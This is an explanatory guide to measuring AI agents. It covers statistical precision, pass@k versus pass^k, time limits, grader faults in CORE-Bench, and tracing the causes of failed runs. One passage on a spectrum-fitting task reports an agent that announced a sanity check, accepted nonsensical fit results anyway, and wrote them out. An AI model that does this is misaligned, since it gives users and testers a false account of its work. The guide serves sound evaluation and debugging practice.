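A low price per run can mislead if the agent often fails. Runta therefore also reports

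cost per pass = average cost per task / pass rate

By this measure OpenAI's Codex CLI was cheapest overall, at $0.94, although another harness had the lowest price per run.

Harder tasks cost more per run but can still be cheap for what the agent achieves. *TheoPhysEval* (Raju, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and graded only their final answers. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, got 98% right at an average cost of under $3 per problem, so one pass through all 50 costs less than $150.

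Few scores are measured a second time. *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of a Hugging Face guide to agent testing, cites a finding that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs examined had a score reported by only one source.

### How many tasks a score needs

Suppose an agent passes 35 of 50 tasks, each run once. Its score is 70%, but another 50 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different one. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a true pass rate *p* and *n* tasks, it is

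SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 50, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 83%. Because *n* is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. With 200 tasks, the standard error is 3.2 points and the interval runs from about 64% to 76%.

At ten minutes a run, 200 runs take about 33 hours one after another, or 100 minutes if 20 run at a time. They cost about $370 at the leaderboard's average price.

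The 100-minute figure is based on all the runs being equally long. The time limits in Runta's test range from 15 minutes to eight hours, and a test that includes an eight-hour run takes at least eight hours, however many machines it uses.

Scores near 0% or 100% vary less. If an agent's true pass rate is 98%, 50 tasks give a standard error of two points. This helps with what Anthropic calls regression evals, which check that an agent can still do what it could do before and should have a pass rate close to 100%. A fall from 98% to 80% on 50 such tasks would be a clear warning, while a fall from 70% to 60% on 50 harder tasks could easily be chance.

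#### Comparing two versions

A team usually wants to know whether a new version of its agent is better than the old one. If each version runs on a separate set of 200 tasks and passes about 70% of them, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about nine points, so a real improvement of five points would often go undetected.

Giving both versions the same 200 tasks costs nothing extra and greatly reduces the margin of error, because an unusually hard task then counts against both. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't affect the difference between their scores. If the versions get different results on only 20 of the 200 tasks, the margin shrinks to about 4.4 points.

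Even so, many published differences are smaller than that. *StateM* (2026), which introduces a harness for command-line tasks, quotes reference scores of 83.1% for GPT-5.5 and 84.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a gap of 1.8 points, or less than two tasks.

### New tasks or more trials

A tester with a budget for 200 runs could run 200 tasks once each or 50 tasks four times each. Using more tasks usually gives a more precise score. Repeating tasks reduces the error from luck within a task, since an agent that can do a task may still fail on a given trial. But it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of tasks, and a set of 50 may happen to be easier or harder than the work the agent will do in practice.

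Let σ_w² be the average variance within a task, σ_b² the variance between the tasks' true pass rates, and *k* the number of trials per task. Then

SE = √(σ_b² / *n* + σ_w² / (*nk*))

More trials reduce only the second term, while more tasks reduce both. Suppose the agent's pass rate is 95% on half of the tasks and 45% on the other half, for an average of 70%. Then σ_b² is 0.0625 and σ_w² is 0.1475.

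| Tasks | Trials per task | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 points |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 4.5 points |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 points |
| 50 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5 points |

Running 200 tasks once each gives a more precise score than repeating the 50 tasks any number of times. In the extreme case, where the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest, repeating them does not make the score more precise.

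Ruby on Rails (2026), a web framework project, gives similar advice about its own test of coding models. It ran 21 tasks three times per model and tells readers to treat the scores as 21 observations rather than 63 independent trials. Runta's 27,280 runs covered only 62 tasks for each pair of harness and model. It estimated its uncertainty on the same principle, by resampling those tasks at random 4,000 times and choosing the best-value harness each time. The same harness won 99.6% of the draws with one model, but with Kimi K3 the official winner came first in only 25%.

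Repeating tasks is still useful, partly because another trial costs a dollar or two, whereas a person has to write and check each new task. The research rubrics described earlier took about 28 hours of human work per request. If the question is only whether a new version does better on these 50 tasks, the choice of tasks no longer matters, and running each task four times reduces the standard error in the example to 2.7 points.

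Repeated trials can also expose broken tasks. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually at fault. Buchanan and colleagues combined agents' results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and none of those agents had ever passed a task called sam-cell-seg. After the maintainers corrected its instructions and tests, agents passed it 53% of the time.

### One success in *k* trials, or *k* in a row

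Repeated trials are also necessary for measuring reliability. **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and **pass^k** is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent passes a task with probability *p* and the trials are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k = *p*^*k*.

In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. The table extends the example and adds an agent that succeeds in 95% of trials.

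| Trials (*k*) | pass@k, 75% agent | pass^k, 75% agent | pass^k, 95% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 95% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% | 86% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 6% | 60% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% | 36% |

pass@k answers whether the agent can produce a solution if it gets several tries. This suits a programmer who asks for five versions of a function and keeps one that passes the tests. It assumes that something can recognise the good version. If an LLM judge has to choose and often passes bad work, the user won't get the full benefit of the extra tries.

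pass^k answers whether people can depend on the agent every time. A refund desk needs this, because a correct refund on the second try doesn't undo a wrong one on the first. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which Kundu (2026), in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed*, describes, grades agents by the records they leave behind and asks whether they can succeed 20 times in a row. To have an even chance of doing so, an agent needs a success rate of about 97% per trial.

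The two measures differ so much that a score means little unless the tester says which one it is. With the StateM harness, GPT-5.5 passed 92.1% of its trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but it solved 88 of the 89 tasks (98.9%) at least once in five trials. A user who gets one attempt should expect the 92.1% success rate.

#### Calculating them from real trials

Testers have to calculate both measures for each task and then average the results across tasks. Applying the formulas to the overall pass rate gives the wrong answer if some tasks are harder than others. In the earlier example, with half the tasks at 95% and half at 45%, pass^3 is 47%, but cubing the average of 70% gives 34%. The true figure is higher because the failures are concentrated in the hard tasks.

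Testers also have to estimate each task's pass rate from a few trials. If the agent passes *c* of *t* trials, an unbiased estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* trials in which every trial passed:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*t*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With four passes in five trials, there are ten groups of three, and four of them contain only passes, so pass^3 is 40%. Cubing 80% would give 51%, which is too high on average. Buchanan and colleagues use the matching formula for pass@k, which counts the groups with at least one pass.

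### How time limits distort scores

Most tests limit how long an agent may work, since a stuck agent could otherwise run indefinitely. The test therefore also measures how well the agent works within that limit.

Buchanan and colleagues compared the Codex and Terminus-2 harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, using the same OpenAI models. Under the standard limits, Codex scored about 20 points higher than Terminus-2 with GPT-5.4 and about 30 points higher with GPT-5.4 mini. According to Park's summary, the largest drop from switching to Terminus-2 was 29.9 points.

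Buchanan and colleagues then allowed up to 32 times as long. Most of the GPT-5.4 gap disappeared, and the GPT-5.4 mini gap shrank to 5 points. The models could therefore solve most of the same tasks with Terminus-2 when given more time. They attribute the gap mainly to speed rather than ability.

*Task-CoEvolve* (2026), which describes software that improves harnesses automatically, found that the standard agent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 waited for a fixed period after each command, even if the command had already finished. These waits took up a quarter to a third of the time allowed, and about a fifth of trials ran out of time. The improved harness checks the terminal and continues as soon as the command is done.

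In Buchanan and colleagues' data, more than half of all failed trials had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, though the harnesses ran different sets of models. The benchmark's software still graded whatever the agent had left in the container when time ran out, and 11.8% of the timed-out trials passed. These trials would probably all have failed in a test that grades only the final response, because an agent that is cut off may never write one.

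Even at the longest limit, when few trials ran out of time except with the smallest models, the agents still failed some tasks. Longer limits can also delay the whole test. Multiplying a 15-minute limit by 32 gives eight hours, and although most agents stop when they finish, a stuck one can hold up the test for that long.

A short time limit is right if the user can't wait. A customer on the phone won't wait eight hours for an agent to find a booking, so a slow success counts as a failure for that job. If the user would wait overnight for a research report, a 15-minute limit wrongly fails agents that could finish it by morning. When the waiting time isn't fixed, the tester can report scores at two time limits to show whether an agent is slow or unable to do the work.

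The time limit also has to be long enough for a correct solution to finish. Terminal-Bench's contributors set limits based on their own use, and some were too tight even for the reference solution. The revised version aims to allow at least 1.5 times the time, memory and processors that the reference solution and its tests need.

Elapsed time also depends on the infrastructure. A busy model provider or a slow container can push a good run past the time limit, so two agents tested on different days may face different conditions. Counting steps or tokens instead avoids this problem but ignores delays that a user would notice.

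### Ways to save time and money

**Small test sets** suit early development, when a single change may have a large effect. Anthropic says more mature agents may need larger and harder sets. If two versions run on separate sets of 50 tasks and each scores around 70%, the margin of error on the difference is 18 points, so the team could reject an improvement or accept a harmful change. A tester could also choose the tasks that best predict the full benchmark score. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* cautions that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard has results for only 13 to 38 agents per benchmark, which limits how reliably testers can use its data to choose those tasks.

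**Parallel runs** save time but not money, and they remove the chance to catch a mistake early. If a test has the wrong database password, a tester who starts 200 tasks at once pays for all of them, when running them in sequence might have revealed the error after two failures. Running five tasks first costs little and catches most such errors. Parallel runs that share a machine or a provider's usage limit can also slow one another down, and some may then time out.

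**Cheaper judges** save little when they read only the final response, because the agent may process millions of tokens while the judge reads one message and perhaps a reference answer. Judging also adds little time. The judges in Advani's study took about four seconds per run, less than 1% of a ten-minute run.

A weaker judge can make the whole test more expensive by requiring more agent runs, so paying more for a better judge is often cheaper overall. In the first example of a judge's errors, a false pass rate of 30% and a false fail rate of 10% made a true gap of ten points look like six. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes nearly three times as many runs, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, and (10/6)² ≈ 2.8.

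A small model trained for one kind of grading makes more sense when the runs already exist, as when a company wants to screen every conversation its agent has had with customers. Advani's word-counting classifiers are an example, but a company would need labelled runs from its own field to train them.

**Single-step tests** are cheap enough to run after every change. Vercel's *Agents are users, so your software needs evals* (2026) recommends using the cheapest kind of test that can catch a given problem. For software that agents use, it suggests many ordinary software tests, which need no model, some tests of a single model call, and fewer tests of whole tasks.

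The cheaper single-step tests can't show whether the agent finished the job. In Vercel's example, a customer asks for a large iced latte for under $8, ready by 9:00, and the agent has to find a café that can make one. The agent may begin with the right search and still choose a café where the drink costs more than $8 after tax and tip. It may also order a hot latte, which the café's system will still record as a successful order. A team could run the single-step tests after every change and the complete tasks before each release, but it would learn of such a mistake only after making many other changes to the agent.

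## CORE-Bench and a spectrum-fitting task: finding out why an agent failed

When a complete run fails, the verdict doesn't show why. The model may have made a mistake, the harness may have limited it, the task may have been impossible, or the grader may have rejected a good answer. Each cause needs a different fix, and a team that guesses wrong may spend weeks improving an agent that already works. On CORE-Bench, most of one model's failures had little to do with the model.

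### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95% with the same model

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. The leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* describes the hardest version, in which the agent receives a paper's code, installs its dependencies, runs it, and answers questions about the results. A program compares the answers with those the benchmark's creators got.

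In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench, and about a week later it scored 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) is the benchmark team's own account of the change. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had replaced the team's standard harness, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code and had also found mistakes in the grading.

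| Harness | Grading | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Original | 42% |
| Claude Code | Original | 78% |
| Claude Code | Eight tasks regraded by hand, one removed | 95% |

The leaderboard's percentages are based on 45 tasks. The model passed 19 of them with the first harness and 35 with the second. Only two of the ten remaining failures were caused by the agent, which couldn't resolve conflicts between software packages or identify the relevant results.

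Changing the harness accounts for 36 of the 53 points, and the other repairs account for 17. Kapoor doesn't report what CORE-Agent would have scored under the repaired grading. If some of its 26 failures were also correct answers marked wrong, the change of harness would account for fewer than 36 points.

#### A harness that suits one model and not another

The same change of harness had very different effects on other Claude models.

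| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Kapoor isn't sure why and offers two hypotheses. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. Neither explains why Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model, also gained. Some of the pattern may be chance, since these are single runs and the gap for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks. Higher spending doesn't explain the gain for Opus 4.5, since the Claude Code run cost $87 and the CORE-Agent runs cost over $150.

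A team that had tested only Opus 4.1 would have kept CORE-Agent, and for that model it may have been the right choice. Calling a harness good or bad without saying which model it runs is therefore misleading. Kapoor recommends that companies name the harness whenever they publish a score.

#### The grader that rejected 96.12

To allow for small differences between runs, the benchmark's authors ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range where the next result should fall. For three results with mean *x̄* and standard deviation *s*, the standard formula for this interval is

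*x̄* ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3), or about *x̄* ± 5*s*.

If the three results are 96.0, 96.1 and 96.2, then *s* is 0.1 and the grader accepts anything from about 95.6 to 96.6. But some papers' code gives exactly the same number every time. Then *s* is 0, the grader accepts only that number, and an agent that rounds its answer fails.

This would explain an example in Anthropic's guide, where the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…. The method allowed no error on the results that were easiest to reproduce. Setting a minimum tolerance, or stating in the task description how many decimal places to give, would have prevented the rejection.

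#### Ambiguous and impossible tasks

Other tasks were worded so loosely that the grader failed valid interpretations. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct technique that differed slightly from the expected one. Together with the rounding problem, these issues affected eight tasks. The team checked the model's answers to all eight by hand and accepted them.

The team removed a ninth task because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. Anthropic adds that some tasks involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible.

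The Kang Lab at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign separates faults in tasks from faults in graders. A task is valid if the agents that can solve it are exactly those with the ability the test is meant to measure. A grader is valid if its verdict correctly shows whether the agent solved the task. The dead link is a fault in the task, and the rejection of 96.12 is a fault in the grader. Graders can also be too lenient. Kapoor mentions that tau-bench once counted empty responses as successes.

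Sometimes a task and its grader each look reasonable but don't match. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told agents in several tasks to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models that followed the instructions and rewarded models that ignored them.

#### Why the faults came to light so late

When the team built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20%, and a grader that rejects correct answers does little visible harm while correct answers are rare. Let θ be the share of answers that are correct and *b* the grader's false fail rate. If the grader never passes a wrong answer, the share of failures that are really correct answers is

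*b*θ / (*b*θ + 1 − θ).

Suppose *b* is 17%. When 20% of answers are correct, only 4% of the failures are mistakes by the grader, and a person who reads ten failed runs will probably find none. When 95% of answers are correct, that share rises to 76%. Kapoor therefore recommends checking the last unsolved tasks on a benchmark by hand.

Checking only the failures can raise a score but never lower it, because any wrong answers the grader passed still count as correct. The hand-checked 95% is also hard to compare with the rest of the leaderboard, which lists no hand-checked score for any other entry. Sonnet 4.5's 62% with Claude Code may also be too low because of correct answers wrongly marked as failures.

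### A spectrum-fitting task with missing files

A Raman spectrum shows how a material scatters laser light, and physicists learn about the material by fitting curves to the spectrum's peaks. Epoch AI quotes the instructions for a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent gets a Raman spectrum of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The agent must fit two peaks and write four numbers for each to results.json.

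Terminal-Bench describes how an early agent failed. The measurements were in wavelengths, but the agent looked for the peaks at the positions they would have in wavenumbers, the usual unit. The fitting software ran without an error and returned nonsense, including negative peak heights. The agent then announced a sanity check and accepted the numbers anyway. Only the transcript reveals the two mistakes behind the wrong numbers in the output file, the overlooked unit and the useless check, which need different fixes.

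Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, rebuilt this task for Hugging Face as an example for other testers. They made eight artificial spectra and ran each model three times on each. According to Park's Korean summary, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, failed 13 times. Eleven of those trials had no result file, and the other two had a wrong fit.

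The model passed 11 of 24 trials (eight tasks with three trials each), or 46%. It produced a file in 13 trials and passed 11 of those, or 85%. A laboratory that saw only the 46% might look for a model that is better at physics, although this one failed mainly because it didn't produce a file. The 85% may overstate the model's ability, since the trials it finished could have been the easier ones.

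A missing result file can also have several causes. The agent may have run out of time, saved the file in the wrong folder, stopped too early, or sent its commands in a form the harness couldn't read. A longer time limit would help only with the first.

#### A shortcut that a weaker grader would have passed

Ghosh and colleagues also tested the grader. They wrote a script that read the peak heights off the spectrum without fitting any curves. It used these heights to calculate the defect ratio, which indicates how damaged the graphene is, and got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks.

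The shortcut probably worked because the peaks in an artificial spectrum are clean. In a noisy measurement with overlapping peaks, the peak heights can be far from the fitted values, so a laboratory that trusted the score could get bad results from real samples. The team added a check of each peak's fitted values, and the script fails it.

Any tester can run the same check before paying for agent runs. A reference solution (a procedure known to solve the task) should pass, and a deliberate shortcut should fail. If either gets the wrong verdict, the tester needs to fix the test first.

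### The same faults with an LLM judge

Ordinary code grades both CORE-Bench and the spectrum task. An LLM judge would probably have accepted 96.12 because it can recognise a rounded number. It might also have accepted some of the unexpected interpretations if its prompt allowed for them.

An LLM judge wouldn't have helped with the other problems. The dataset would still have been missing, and CORE-Agent would still have limited Opus 4.5's performance. A judge that compared the defect ratio with a reference answer would have passed the shortcut, as a weak grading program would. A judge that read only the final response could also have passed a run with no result file, whereas Hugging Face's code at least checked for one.

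An LLM judge can also be the cause of a failed result, and its errors are harder to trace than a program's. When a program rejects 96.12, a developer can read the line of code responsible and test a fix. A judge may reject an answer on one run and accept it on the next, and the explanation it writes may not be the real reason for its verdict.

### From a failed verdict to a cause

Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight from Boston to Chicago on Friday morning. The agent recommends the 9:15, the reference answer is the 7:40, and the judge fails the response. The tester can look for the cause in six steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

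1. **Rerun the judge and the agent separately.** If the judge changes its verdict on the same response, the criteria are probably unclear. If the verdict stands, the tester runs the agent again. An agent that normally passes this task three times in four will fail a single trial 25% of the time, but it will fail four in a row only 0.4% of the time. It is worth repeating the run with more memory and processing power too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of six percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the machines with the most resources and those with the least.

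2. **Check the task and the reference answer.** The tester solves the task by hand with the agent's tools, or runs the reference solution. Perhaps the airline has changed its timetable and the 7:40 no longer exists. "Cheapest" could also mean with or without a checked bag, in which case both flights might be right.

3. **Read the judge's reasons.** "The departure time differs from the reference" and "the response doesn't give the price" call for different repairs, and the second may be a demand the traveller never made. The explanation is only a lead, since a judge can detect a fault and misname it.

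4. **Read the transcript.** A transcript of a successful trial on the same task is a great help, because the tester can look for the point where the two runs diverge. If the agent did everything right with the information it had, the fault may lie in the harness. For example, a search tool that returns only the ten most popular flights could leave out the 7:40.

5. **Find the first bad step.** This is the earliest step that, if corrected, would have let the run succeed. Suppose the agent searched for flights on Saturday, compared them correctly and recommended the cheapest. The last message contains the wrong flight, but the mistake happened in the first search. To confirm this, the tester changes the date in that call to Friday and lets the agent continue from there, ideally several times. If it still fails, there is at least one more fault.

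6. **Write a single-step test for it.** The input is everything the model had received before the bad search, and the expected output is a search with Friday's date. Such a test is cheap enough for a developer to try several corrections in an afternoon.

The tester then has to repeat the whole task, because correcting one mistake may expose another that the agent hadn't reached before. Reading a few transcripts of runs that passed also helps, because they would reveal a shortcut like the one in the spectrum task. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has examined the details of the test and read some transcripts.

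### How well models find the failing step

People needed about two hours to read and annotate the transcript of one agent's run on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, so testers would like a model to trace the causes of failures instead.

Early results were poor. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, tested whether models could identify which agent had caused the failure and at which step. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%. On TRAIL, another benchmark from 2025, the best model scored 11% at identifying both the location and the type of each error.

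In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges examine, step by step, 225 runs by customer-service and data-analysis agents. Whenever a judge flagged a step as an error and explained why, a data scientist decided whether the flag and the explanation were right. The strongest judge flagged the right location about 88% of the time, but agreed with people on the reasoning only about 65% of the time. If both figures are shares of all its flags, out of 100 flags, 12 are false alarms, 23 mark a real error but explain it poorly, and 65 are right on both counts. A developer who acted on the explanations without checking them would start on the wrong repair about a third of the time.

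The 88% can't be compared with the 14.2% on Who&When, because it doesn't show how many errors the judge missed. The annotators reviewed only the steps that judges had flagged, so a judge that flagged one obvious mistake and overlooked nine subtle ones would score very well. Judges that trace a known failure also have an advantage over the ones in *Counsel*, which saw each step without knowing what happened next. Even this limited checking took people 20 to 30 minutes per run.

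A newer test, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), splits 305 long computer tasks into an average of 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent must complete in order. An ordinary end-state score is zero whether the agent fails at the first subgoal or the ninth. With subgoals, a tester can start looking for the cause at the first one the agent didn't complete, which may narrow the search from hundreds of steps to a few dozen.

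People labelled every step, and the team then compared LLM judges' labels with the human ones. The best judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning effort. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, for that judge and for people labelling the same runs independently.

| What the judge decides about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the agent is working on | 97.0 | 98.4 |
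| Whether that subgoal is possible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step makes progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completes the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge is nearly as good as people at finding the subgoal where a run stalled. It costs about 80 cents per run, while the human annotators needed 5 to 20 hours. It is much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. People marked the subgoal as impossible in 15.3% of cases and the judge in 5.1%, so the judge missed at least about two-thirds of them. More reasoning effort generally made this worse.

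That weakness matters for debugging because an impossible subgoal is a fault in the task. A developer who relied on the judge would often blame the agent for it, much as CORE-Bench counted the missing dataset as a failure by Opus 4.5. The low score for progress is also a problem, since the first bad step often only looks useful.

Neither *Counsel* nor *OSWorld-Pro* directly tests whether a model can find the first bad step, so it is unclear how much current models have improved on the 14.2%. For now, it seems sensible to have a model suggest a few suspicious steps and a person confirm the cause by correcting a suspected step and continuing the run. The reference solution is still the better way to check whether the task is possible.

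### Why the score is still black-box

A tester can read transcripts to find out why an agent failed and still be doing black-box evaluation, as long as the transcripts don't affect the score. If the judge never sees them, two runs with the same response still get the same score on average, as at the simulated refund desk. Similarly, Terminal-Bench 2.0's tests check only the final state of the container and not the agent's commands, according to Snorkel AI, a company that builds datasets for AI.

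Grading the transcript itself, often called trace grading, can give different scores to two agents that give the same answer. In Anthropic's example of a support agent, code checks that the agent solved the problem in no more than ten turns. This check is useful when the customer's time matters, but the tester should report it separately so that readers can tell whether an agent got worse at its job or only slower.

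The distinction can blur during debugging. If a tester reads a failed run, decides that the agent's approach was sensible and changes the verdict to a pass, the score now depends partly on the transcript. If the tester instead learns from the transcript that the grader rejects rounded numbers, they can correct the grader and regrade every agent's answers, including those that passed, so that the score still depends only on the answers.

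Debugging can also inflate later scores. An agent whose developers have fixed every failure on 50 tasks will do well on those tasks, partly because of fixes that don't help on any others. Testers therefore need some tasks that nobody has used for debugging. The CORE-Bench team had prepared a private set based on different papers, to use once an agent passed 80% on the original tasks. Kapoor announced that the team would now open this set for testing.
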